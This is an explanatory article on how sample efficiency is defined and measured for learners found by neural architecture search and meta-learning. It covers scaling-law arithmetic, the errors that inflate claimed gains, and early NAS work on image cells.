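# Sample efficiency of learners found by neural architecture search and meta-learning

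## The learner, the search and four kinds of efficiency

Neural architecture search and meta-learning automate the design of machine-learning systems. Ordinarily a researcher chooses the wiring of a neural network and the rule by which it adjusts to data. In architecture search a computer chooses the wiring, and in meta-learning it can also choose the adjustment rule or the values from which adjustment starts. Both ideas date from the late 1980s, but architecture search became a large field only after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published a search driven by reinforcement learning in 2017. *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2023), reports more than 1,000 papers in two years.

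Much of the appeal of neural architecture search and meta-learning is that a better-designed system might reach the same performance with less data or computation. Such claims are easy to misread because researchers use "sample-efficient" to describe largely unrelated quantities.

### Learners and the two loops

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes it through layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a prediction, such as "cat". The architecture fixes which operations happen in which order and how many weights there are, and training sets the values of those weights. In each training step, a program feeds the network an example and measures the error as a single number, the loss. It then computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight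 a small step that way. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch, and a training run may take hundreds of epochs.

A learner is an architecture together with its training rule and starting weights, before it has seen the task's data. Training the learner on that data produces the trained network. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) formalizes this by defining a learning algorithm as a mapping from a sequence of labelled examples to a hypothesis, meaning a finished predictor.

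Designing a learner automatically takes two nested loops. The inner loop trains one learner on one task. The outer loop checks how well that went, changes the learner and starts the inner loop again. For architecture search, White and colleagues write the pair as

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_w \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a).$$

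The right-hand part is the inner loop, which finds the weights *w\** with the lowest loss on the training data for a given architecture *a*. The left-hand part is the outer loop, which searches the permitted architectures 𝒜 for the one whose trained version has the lowest loss on validation data (examples kept out of training). The outer loop uses validation data because judging by training loss would favour whichever learner memorises best.

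### A search over 81 networks

Neural architecture search (NAS) has three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the search may pick. The search strategy is the procedure for picking the next one to try. Performance estimation is the method of judging a candidate, preferably without training it in full.

Suppose a network for classifying small photographs has four layers, and each layer can be one of three operations: a convolution over 3×3 patches, a convolution over single pixels, or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. The search space then holds 3⁴ = 81 networks. The simplest strategy is to train them all fully, which takes 8,100 epochs if each network needs 100.

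Performance estimation takes less computation if the search trains each candidate for 5 epochs, then retrains the best three from scratch for the full 100. This reduces the total to 405 + 300 = 705 epochs. It works only if the networks that perform best after 5 epochs still perform best after 100, which is not guaranteed.

A better strategy cuts the number of candidates tested instead. An evolutionary search might test ten networks at random, take the best, and test every variant with one layer changed. Any network here has eight such variants (four layers, two alternatives each), so two rounds add at most 16 tests, for a total of at most 26 instead of 81. The search may miss the best network, for example if every series of single-layer changes leading to it includes a bad network.

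Real search spaces are far bigger. Ten layers with three choices each give 59,049 networks, and common spaces, according to White and colleagues, range from a few thousand architectures to more than 10²⁰. Nobody can try them all, so the people who set up a search have to decide how much of the design to fix in advance. A small space of hand-picked options is quick to search but contains mostly variants of known designs. A large space of basic components allows for new designs but takes much longer to search. Automated search therefore still depends on human judgement, much of which now goes into defining the search space.

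### What meta-learning can change

The search over 81 networks has one task, and its outer loop changes only the wiring. Meta-learning typically trains across many tasks so that the result learns a new task faster. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the inner loop as working over the examples of one task and the outer loop as working over the set of tasks. The outer loop can also change nearly anything that shapes learning. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) lists starting weights, the update rule, the loss function and the architecture, among others.

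MAML, the best-known method for meta-learning starting weights, takes a few training steps from its current starting weights on each of several tasks. It then measures the loss on held-back examples of each task and adjusts the starting weights so that the same few steps would have led to a lower loss. Repeating this often enough yields starting weights from which any task in the family can be learned in a few steps. To meta-learn an update rule, researchers replace the hand-written formula for the training step with a small trainable function that takes the gradient (the computed direction of change) as input and outputs the step.

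Some meta-trained networks learn new tasks without changing their weights. Experience of the new task changes the activity in their memory, which changes their behaviour. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* (Sandbrink and Summerfield, 2024) distinguishes this learning "in context" from learning "in weights".

Ordinary pretraining, where a network trains on one large body of data and then adapts to something else, resembles meta-learning. Hospedales and colleagues distinguish the two by their outer objective. Meta-learning scores a starting point by how well learning goes from there, while pretraining only minimises the loss on the earlier data, in the hope that the weights will be useful later. Usage of the term is loose, however. Hospedales and colleagues count architecture search by gradient descent as meta-learning and exclude random search over settings, though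 they concede that a broad reading of their own definition would include it.

### Inductive bias

Two networks can fit every training image and still make different predictions for a new one. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution to another that fits the data equally well. The standard definition, given in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) after Tom Mitchell, is a preference that is independent of the observed data.

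Convolution is the classic example. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, say 3×3, across the image and applies the same nine weights at every position. This builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A network that has learned to detect an ear in the top left corner will also detect one in the bottom right without having seen one there. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output positions, so it has to learn to detect an ear separately in each place. For a 32×32 greyscale image and an output of the same size, it needs 1,024 × 1,024, or about a million, weights.

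Li and colleagues point out that a wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one. The difference in sample efficiency comes from the combination of architecture and training rule. When plain gradient descent trains a fully connected network from random Gaussian starting weights, it treats all directions in the input space alike. Rotating every training and test example in the same way leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The learner therefore does not favour individual pixels over arbitrary mixtures of pixels.

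A warm-up example from Li and colleagues shows why this hurts. Each input has *d* numbers, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1. The label is the sign of that number. Because of the rotation symmetry, a prediction can depend only on how the new input lines up with the training inputs, and an input whose non-zero number is in a new position lines up with none of them. After *d*/2 examples, the learner is still guessing on at least half the positions. For a harder task, deciding whether the first half of the inputs has a larger sum of squares than the second half, they prove that every learner with this symmetry needs a number of examples that grows as *d*², while a convolutional network needs a constant number. Adam, a popular training rule that scales the step for each weight separately, breaks the rotation symmetry, and the gap they can prove for it, on another task, is of order *d*. The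 definition of a learner therefore has to include the training rule, because the same wiring can need very different amounts of data under different rules.

A bias can also hurt learning. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2011) treats bias as the choice of the set of solutions available to the learner. If that set contains no good solution, no amount of data will help. For example, a network that discards all information about position will never learn to tell whether a mark is in the left or right half of a picture.

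### Four quantities

| Quantity | What one counts | Where the count begins |
|---|---|---|
| Data to learn from scratch | Examples, tokens of text, or steps in an environment | Random starting weights |
| Data to adapt after meta-training | The same units, from the new task only | A learner already shaped by other tasks |
| Compute to reach a target | Arithmetic operations | The start of the training run |
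| Candidates to test | Learners tried and scored | The start of the search |

Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how few examples a learner needs to reach a stated performance. Li and colleagues define sample complexity as the smallest number of examples needed to keep the error below a chosen level with a chosen probability, so the number depends on both the level and the probability.

The sample count also depends on where counting starts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, reports that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt, a step towards human "test-time sample efficiency". The paper also lists as a limitation that GPT-3 had first been trained on much more text than a person meets in a lifetime.

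In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small language models of 124 million weights on single-digit arithmetic with almost every use of zero removed, then measured how many examples with zero the models needed to catch up. Models first trained on English text, cleaned of mathematical symbols and nearly all digits, needed about half as many examples as models without this pretraining. The models needed tens or hundreds of examples, so pretraining saved hundreds at most. Judging by the stated training settings, the pretraining used about 48 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The pretrained models were about twice as efficient in the data needed to adapt, but they used several hundred thousand times as much data in total, because the arithmetic training that both kinds of model went through came to only 10,000 short problems, or roughly 100,000 tokens.

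Compute efficiency, meaning how few operations a learner needs to reach a stated performance, can fall as sample efficiency rises. Training compute is roughly the number of operations per example, times the number of examples, times the number of passes. Suppose the winner among the 81 networks reaches 90% accuracy with 20,000 images where a hand-designed network needs 40,000, but uses three times as many operations per image. With equal passes, it needs half the data and one and a half times the compute. That trade is worthwhile for medical scans, where labels are expensive, but not where images are free.

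Search efficiency is how few candidates a search must test before it finds a good one. It describes the outer loop, not the learner that the search produces. *Sample-Efficient Neural Architecture Search by Learning Actions for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) uses "sample-efficient" in this sense, with each "sample" being a candidate network.

Their method, Latent Action NAS, was motivated by a comparison of two ways to search a set of 1,364 plain convolutional networks. These networks have one to five layers, with a choice of two widths and two patch sizes in each layer. A search can build them layer by layer, or it can fix the depth first and then fill in the rest. Both approaches can reach every network, but fixing the depth first finds the best one much sooner, because depth separates good networks from bad ones early. Latent Action NAS learns such divisions from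 results. It tests some random candidates, fits a linear formula that predicts accuracy from a description of the architecture, and splits the space into a better and a worse part. It then keeps splitting each part until it has a tree of regions. It draws new candidates mostly from the regions that look best, but occasionally tries neglected ones in case an early split was wrong. It uses the new candidates' scores in the next round of fitting.

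This search tested 800 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, while the evolutionary search that produced the earlier AmoebaNet tested 27,000. Computing time fell less steeply, from 3,150 GPU-days to 150. With the same treatment of the training images, the small version of the new network had an error rate of 2.27%, compared with 2.55% for the small AmoebaNet. Wang and colleagues reached their headline accuracy of 99% with a larger network and heavier manipulation of the images.

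All of this supports the title's claim about the efficiency of the search, but it does not show whether the winning network needs fewer photographs. That network was retrained for 600 epochs and compared on final accuracy, but it was not tested with, say, half the images. The efficiency of the search also depends on the search space. The method was about 700 times faster than random search on a benchmark of some 420,000 networks and 22 times faster on one of 59,049, and for the first 500 or so candidates it was no better. In the benchmark runs it began with 200 random candidates, which is more than the whole space in the example of 81 networks.

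### Ten examples after a billion

A learner that masters a new task from ten examples, after meta-training on a billion examples of related tasks, is very efficient at adapting. But starting from random weights, it has used a billion and ten examples, which is very inefficient as a way of learning that one task. The number of examples also doesn't measure compute, or how many designs somebody tried before settling on this one.

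DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) describes one such learner in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The team trained an agent in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, and the first phase of training alone took four billion steps. With its weights frozen, the agent then adapted to unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as fast as trained human players.

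*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents TabPFN, a model that fills in missing values in spreadsheets. It was trained once, for two weeks on eight graphics processors, on about 100 million artificial tables. It takes a whole new table as input and makes its predictions in a single pass. On classification tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rival methods did after four hours of tuning. Both had the same rows, so the result shows higher accuracy and less compute per new table, but not how many fewer rows TabPFN would need to match its rivals. Because the training tables were artificial, training used processor time but no scarce data.

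Baxter worked out how the data used to find a bias relates to the data needed for each task. If a learner trains on *n* related tasks that share a useful set of features, the examples needed per task grow no faster than *a* + *b*/*n*. Here *a* is the number needed when the right bias is already known, and *b* measures how large the choice of possible biases is. As *n* grows, this bound falls towards *a*, because the tasks split *b* among them. In the hard case, the ten examples correspond to *a*, and the billion were used to find the bias. If a learner starting from nothing would need 100,000 examples per task, finding the bias saves data overall only after about 10,000 new tasks.

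Baxter's guarantee covers new tasks from the same family as the old ones, but it may be hard to tell how new a task is. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* leaves open whether GPT-3 learns a task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. A simple count suggests that learning from a few examples must rely mostly on recognition, broadly understood. For a given set of inputs, ten yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. Any other information about the task that the finished predictor uses was already in the learner or the inputs.

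## How savings in data and compute are measured

To compare the sample efficiency of two learners, a researcher trains each on several different amounts of data and plots its learning curve, which shows performance against the amount of data. The researcher then picks a level of performance and reads off how much data each learner needed to reach it. The data multiplier is the baseline's amount divided by the new learner's amount. The compute multiplier is the same ratio for the number of arithmetic operations.

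Take the network from the previous section that needs half as many images as a hand-designed one to reach 90% accuracy, but three times as many operations per image. If both make the same number of passes, the rest of their curves might look like this:

| Accuracy | Images, hand-designed | Images, new | Data multiplier | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8,000 | 6,400 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
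| 90% | 40,000 | 20,000 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 93% | 160,000 | 40,000 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 95% | never | 100,000 | undefined | undefined |

"Twice as data-efficient" means little without a stated accuracy. On the same two curves, the data multiplier ranges from 1.25 to 4 depending on the accuracy chosen. The new network needs more compute than the hand-designed network to reach 90% accuracy, but less to reach 93%. Neither the data multiplier nor the compute multiplier is defined at 95%, because the hand-designed network levels off below that accuracy.

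The compute that a better learner saves can depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, with small LSTMs, an older kind of language model that reads text one token at a time. The Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. The paper therefore defines the compute multiplier as a function *f*(*C*), where the new learner needs *C*/*f*(*C*) operations to match a baseline trained with *C*. The gain is scale-dependent if *f* changes with *C*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes a compute gain as a leftward shift of the learning curve, and the size of that shift can vary along the curve.

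*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that gains that stay constant with scale are more common than gains that grow. The paper's own best Transformer variant has a multiplier that grows with scale, reaching 1.55 at 10²⁰ operations.

In practice each curve consists of a handful of training runs, so the losses between them have to be estimated. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) joins the baseline's measured losses with straight lines and finds the compute at which the baseline would match the new method's loss. If the new method reaches a lower loss than every baseline run, the last line is extended past the largest run, and the multiplier depends on that extrapolation.

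*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) fits only one curve of loss against training tokens, for a reference learner. It converts the loss of any other training strategy into "effective data", the number of tokens the reference learner would need to reach the same loss, and compares two strategies by the ratio of their effective data. This takes little compute, but *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) notes that the ratio depends on the reference curve's exponent and on the loss at which the curve levels off. Near that loss the curve is almost flat, so a tiny difference in loss becomes a large difference in effective data.

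### The scaling law

For language models, researchers often replace the separate curves with one formula, a scaling law, that predicts loss from model size and training data:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here *L* is the loss at the end of training, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Text can't be predicted perfectly, so some loss, *E*, would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The term with *A* is the extra loss from having only *N* weights, and the term with *B* is the extra loss from training on only *D* tokens. The exponents *a* and *b* set how fast these two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow. With *b* = 0.366, doubling the data cuts the last term by 22%.

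*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) fitted this formula, often called the Chinchilla law after the model built with its help, to more than 400 training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of those runs from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. It found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the constants had been rounded too coarsely. Rounding *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original constants imply that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per weight. The refitted ones imply about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. The examples below use the refitted values: *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *a* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *b* = 0.3658.

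Training compute is roughly *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and computing the gradient takes twice as many operations. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must therefore train on fewer tokens. An intermediate model size gives the lowest loss for that budget, *L\**(*C*).

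### What a data multiplier is worth in compute

Suppose a new learner has the same data multiplier *k* at every model size and every amount of data. Its loss with *D* tokens is then the baseline's loss with *kD* tokens. If both learners cost 6*ND* to train, the best the new one can do with a budget *C* is

$$L^*_{\text{new}}(C) = \min_{6ND = C} L(N, kD) = \min_{6ND' = kC} L(N, D') = L^*(kC).$$

The middle step substitutes *D′* = *kD*. If 6*ND* = *C*, then 6*ND′* = *kC*, so the new learner can reach exactly the same losses with budget *C* as the baseline can with budget *kC*. A data multiplier of *k* is therefore also a compute multiplier of *k*. The proof does not depend on the exponents in the scaling law, but it does assume that compute is proportional to *ND* and that both learners split their compute optimally between *N* and *D*.

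For example, with 1.36 × 10²⁰ operations, the baseline does best with 1 billion weights and 22.7 billion tokens, and reaches a loss of 2.514. With four times that budget, it does best with 2.04 billion weights and 44.6 billion tokens, and reaches 2.361. A learner with a data multiplier of 4 can reach 2.361 on the original budget, saving the full factor of 4 in compute, but it has to train a larger model on fewer tokens (2.04 billion weights and 11.2 billion tokens). If it keeps the baseline's split of 1 billion weights and 22.7 billion tokens, it reaches only 2.379, which the baseline could match with 3.3 times the original compute.

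The equivalence fails when the new learner needs more operations per token. If it needs *c* times as many at the same number of weights, its compute multiplier is only *k*/*c*. With *k* = 4 and *c* = 3, the multiplier is 1.33, and the original compute budget gives a loss of 2.479 instead of 2.361. At *c* = 4 the learner saves no compute, although it still needs only a quarter of the data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split with a general constant in place of the 6. A different constant changes the best number of tokens per weight, but not how fast model size and data should grow with compute.

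*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a public platform for comparing language-model architectures, measures a model's size in training operations per token instead of weights, so compute equals size times tokens for any architecture. A learner that uses more operations per token counts as a larger model.

A compute multiplier does not show whether a saving came from using data or weights more efficiently. A design that needs a quarter of the weights to reach the same loss on the same data also has a compute multiplier of 4, by the same proof with *N* in place of *D*. Fitting *A* and *B* for each architecture can separate the two sources. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) does this for a Transformer and a hybrid that replaces some of its attention layers with recurrent ones. The paper fixes both exponents at 0.22 for all architectures, which makes the remaining constants easier to compare. Its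 fitted curves suggest that the hybrid's advantage comes mainly from using data more efficiently.

If only *B* differs between two learners, the data multiplier is the ratio of the old *B* to the new one, raised to the power 1/*b*. A 10% lower *B* has the same effect as 1.6 times the data when *b* is 0.22, but only 1.3 times when *b* is 0.366. An error in the exponent can therefore change the multiplier substantially.

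### Four test designs

A claimed speedup is the amount of a resource the baseline needs to reach a target, divided by the amount the new method needs. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that the resource may be tokens, steps, operations or seconds. Which learners do well depends on which of these is measured.

| Design | Score | What it rewards | What it lets slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data, free compute | Lowest loss | Getting more out of each example | Training compute, and often the cost of running the result |
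| Fixed time | Lowest loss | Fast code as well as fast learning | Data, since a faster program reads more of it |
| Fixed loss, fewest tokens | Tokens used | Progress per token | Operations per token |
| Fixed number of environment steps | Reward earned | Reuse of past experience | Compute between steps, and earlier training |

Measuring efficiency with fixed data and unlimited compute suits a field that is running out of data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) starts from 200 million tokens and estimates the loss that each training recipe would approach with unlimited compute. It then calculates how many tokens the standard recipe would need to match that loss. By this measure, its two improved recipes are 2.29 and 5.17 times as data-efficient as the standard one. These figures do not measure savings in compute, because the method does not count the compute used.

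The scaling law is also unreliable here. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, tuning the number of passes each time, and found that the Chinchilla law did not describe the results well. That law comes from runs that mostly used each text once, and a model learns less from its tenth pass over a text than from its first.

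When training time is fixed, the result depends on the hardware as much as on the learner. A network that learns less from each token can win because it runs faster on the chip and so processes more tokens. This speed is useful to someone renting the chip by the hour, but it is not evidence of sample efficiency. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, instead fixes the target loss and measures the time taken to reach it.

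Counting the tokens a learner needs to reach a fixed loss comes closest to the definition of sample efficiency, provided model size is held fixed, because a larger version of the same network also needs fewer tokens. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, includes such a test and limits other resources. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) counts tokens to compare optimizers, which are training rules such as Adam. Token counts approximate compute fairly well in that comparison, because the more compute-intensive optimizers add less than 10% per step when implemented well.

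Hardware can still affect a token count because it influences the choice of batch size, the amount of text processed before each weight update. Wen and colleagues disagree with another benchmark about which optimizers are best, and attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. They had 128 chips, which only large batches use fully, while the other group apparently had one to eight GPUs, for which smaller batches may work better.

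In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the usual unit is the environment step, which is one action and its result. The Atari 100k benchmark, for example, allows 100,000 steps per video game, or about two hours of play. Between steps, the agent can do any amount of training on stored experience or inside a model it has built of the game, and the step count excludes this. Excluding it makes sense for a robot, whose steps take time and wear out parts, but less sense for a simulator that produces steps with very little time or compute. The units need checking, because Atari agents usually hold each action for four frames, so 100,000 steps are 400,000 frames. A step count for a new task also leaves out any meta-training.

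### Errors that inflate a gain

Small differences in loss correspond to sizeable multipliers. In the worked example, lowering the loss by 0.01, from 2.514 to 2.504, is equivalent to using about 8% more data or compute. Anything that shifts the loss by a few hundredths can therefore produce an apparent saving.

The biggest known source of such shifts in measured savings is an untuned baseline. Papers on new optimizers often claim speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, the standard optimizer. Wen and colleagues took the AdamW settings that many of these papers had copied from GPT-3 and changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. This alone made training up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals equally thoroughly. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for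 models with 1.2 billion weights.

For a fair comparison, each method has to be tuned separately, because the best settings differ between methods. The optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings to tune for AdamW and recommends comparable tuning budgets for the methods being compared. Old architectures need tuning too. When Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM with the published recommendation for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, its loss was 6.5, compared with 5.9 without dropout. On their fitted LSTM curve, a gap of that size corresponds to roughly eight times the compute.

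Seed noise is the variation between runs of the same learner that differ only in random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Suppose the final loss varies with a standard deviation of 0.004. Someone who tests 100 equally good learners once each should expect the best to look about 0.01 better than average, because the best of 100 random draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations out. They would then report an 8% saving where there is none. Chen and colleagues gave each candidate one seed and scored each search by the best of up to 100 experiments. Their larger gains are far too big to be explained by seed noise, but it may explain the order of two close results.

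A search that keeps whichever learners score best on one validation set will also gradually come to favour those that happen to suit its examples. Retraining the winner with new seeds removes the luck of the original run from its score, but not the advantage of suiting the validation set. To remove that advantage, the researcher needs to score the winner on test data that played no part in the search.

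Another mistake is to ignore repeated tokens when measuring compute. Suppose the baseline trains on 1 billion tokens once, and a new learner of the same size reaches the same loss by training on 250 million tokens eight times. The new learner's data multiplier is 4 if only distinct tokens are counted. But it has processed 2 billion tokens, so its compute multiplier is 0.5. Reporting the data multiplier as the saving in compute would overstate it by a factor of eight.

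The learning-rate schedule causes a subtler error. Most training runs start with large steps and shrink them towards the end, which lowers the loss considerably. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than about 25% longer than the run clearly harms the final result. Taking intermediate losses from one long run therefore makes short training look worse than it is. They argue that this error contributed to an earlier, influential scaling study's recommendation to put most extra compute into larger models instead of more data.

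The opposite happens when a search tunes the schedule to short runs. Chen and colleagues report one program, found with ten-minute runs, that needed 43% fewer tokens than the reference program to reach the quality it had after 30 minutes. By 60 minutes the reference was ahead, because the new program's learning rate had reached its minimum after about 27 minutes. Wen and colleagues also saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross while the learning rate was falling, so they compare only finished runs.

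Multiplying separately measured gains overstates the total. Gundlach and colleagues tested four later improvements to the Transformer one at a time, and the product of the gains was a factor of 3.55. When the four were combined, the measured gain was a factor of 1.33.

### Accuracy per unit of energy

Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2024), in *A framework for measuring the training efficiency of a neural architecture*, tried to give each architecture a single score. They divide a trained network's accuracy by the energy used to train it, a ratio that *Energy Efficiency of Training Neural Network Architectures* (2023) had already applied to image networks. They extend this by averaging the ratio over several model sizes and four stopping rules: after 50 epochs, at a target accuracy, when accuracy stops improving, or when an energy budget runs out.

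Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher tested a measure of efficiency on five sizes each of LeNet, a small convolutional network, and a Bayesian version of it, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single one. LeNet scored 4.5 times as high as the Bayesian version on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 5.2 times as high on CIFAR-10. They conclude that differences in efficiency grow with the difficulty of the task.

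The averages combine very different results. On MNIST, LeNet's advantage is 1.4 with a fixed energy budget, 3.1 after 50 epochs and 15 at a target accuracy. The 15 is doubtful because one of the five Bayesian networks used to calculate it is listed with a tenth of the energy use of its neighbours, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. Correcting it would raise the 15 to about 40 and the overall MNIST figure from 4.5 to 4.9, and most of the difference between the two tasks would disappear.

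A bigger problem is the ratio itself, which favours stopping early because the first gains in accuracy take little training and the last few points take much more. The largest LeNet's score after 4 epochs, at 97.5% accuracy, was more than six times its score after 50 epochs, at 99.4%. A multiplier avoids this by comparing the resources used to reach equal performance. The score also leaves out the number of examples the network needed, so it cannot measure sample efficiency.

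Recent comparisons of architectures still test several sizes but no longer use a single score. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), written for high-energy physics, compares architectures by the lowest loss each reaches on a fixed budget of some resource, which could also be energy. Before comparing, it tunes the learning rate and batch size for every combination of model size and training length, and picks the best combination for the budget.

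Wang and colleagues standardize this comparison on *ArchSpace*. A candidate architecture and the baseline train on the same data at five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and are compared by their curves of lowest loss against compute. Contributors with little compute can reuse the baseline's model sizes, learning rates and batch sizes. Others can search over model size, or over all three. Reusing the baseline's settings saves compute but can put a very different architecture at a disadvantage, so the likely error is to understate a gain.

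They also change the formula by adding the size and data terms together and then raising the sum to a further power, which lowers the average error at the best settings from about 0.5% of the loss to 0.1%. In the worked example, a 0.5% error in the loss would shift a compute multiplier by about 10%.

Extrapolating a scaling law to larger runs is risky even when the law fits well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla law to small runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. *ArchSpace* therefore has a second phase, which trains models of both architectures with 1 billion weights on 150 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion tokens of long documents. That is roughly nine times the compute of the largest run in the first phase.

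## Inductive biases found by architecture search

A learner needs fewer examples when its design rules out wrong answers in advance. Learning theory has a simple formula for the saving. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set *H* of possible predictors, called hypotheses, one of which is always right. It returns any hypothesis that fits all *m* training examples. The risk is that a bad hypothesis, meaning one that is wrong on more than a fraction *e* of new examples, fits the training examples by luck. A bad hypothesis fits one random example with probability below 1 − *e*, and all *m* of them with probability below (1 − *e*)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−*em*). Since there are at most |*H*| bad hypotheses, the chance that any of them fits everything is below |*H*| exp(−*em*). To keep this chance below *d*, it is enough that

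$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/d)}{e}.$$

One example task is to detect whether a 32×32 black-and-white image contains a certain 3×3 pattern. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns and 900 places where one could be. A learner restricted to the same pattern everywhere, as a convolution is, has 512 hypotheses. With *e* and *d* both at 5%, it needs (6.24 + 3.00)/0.05, or 185 images. Allowing a different pattern in each place raises the number of hypotheses to 512⁹⁰⁰, for which the formula gives about 112,000 images.

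The formula gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed, so the ratio of 600 is not a measured data multiplier. The bound depends on the logarithm of |*H*|, so removing half of the hypotheses lowers it by only 14 images in either case, and a bias has to remove an enormous share of them to make much difference.

### Where the bound stops describing deep networks

A neural network also has finitely many hypotheses, because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. The small version of NASNet-A, an image network found by architecture search in 2017, has 3.3 million weights and misclassifies 2.65% of the CIFAR-10 test images. At 32 bits per weight, ln|*H*| is about 73 million, and by the formula it would take 2.8 billion training images to guarantee an error that low, compared with the 50,000 in CIFAR-10.

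The bound fails here because it depends on the number of hypotheses and not on which ones the learner prefers. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that standard image networks can memorise CIFAR-10 even when every label is random. The same networks predict new images well when trained on the true labels, although the hypotheses available to them are the same. Larger language models also reach a given loss with fewer tokens, whereas the bound implies that larger networks need more data.

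A refined version of the formula allows for preferences among hypotheses by giving each hypothesis *h* a probability *P*(*h*) before any data arrive and replacing ln|*H*| with ln(1/*P*(*h*)). A hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a thousand then adds 6.9/*e* examples to the number needed, however many other hypotheses there are. This is closer to how architecture and training rule act together in a deep network, but calculating *P* for a realistic network is impractical. Researchers have to train candidate networks and compare them, which architecture search automates.

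### Image cells

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one network, the controller, to design others through a sequence of choices. For each convolutional layer, the controller chose a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It could also add skip connections, which carry a layer's output directly to a much later layer. Zoph and Le trained each proposed network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, measured its accuracy on another 5,000, and adjusted the controller to make the choices behind accurate networks more likely. The best of 12,800 networks, after some tuning, had a test error of 3.65%, which was 0.09 percentage points below that of the best similar network designed by hand.

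The same method produced a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of networks such as the LSTM. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, it reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token, where lower is better) of 62.4, beating the previous best by 3.6. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) lists a later result of 57.3 for an ordinary LSTM with better regularisation, meaning measures against memorising, so better training of an old design had improved perplexity more than the new cell had.

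NASNet narrowed the search to small modules called cells. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) fixed the overall network by hand as a stack of repeated cells. The controller designed only two types of cell, one that keeps the image size and one that halves it. Each cell has five blocks. For each block, the controller picked two earlier outputs, an operation for each, and a way to combine the results. The researchers chose the 13 available operations because they were common in published networks.

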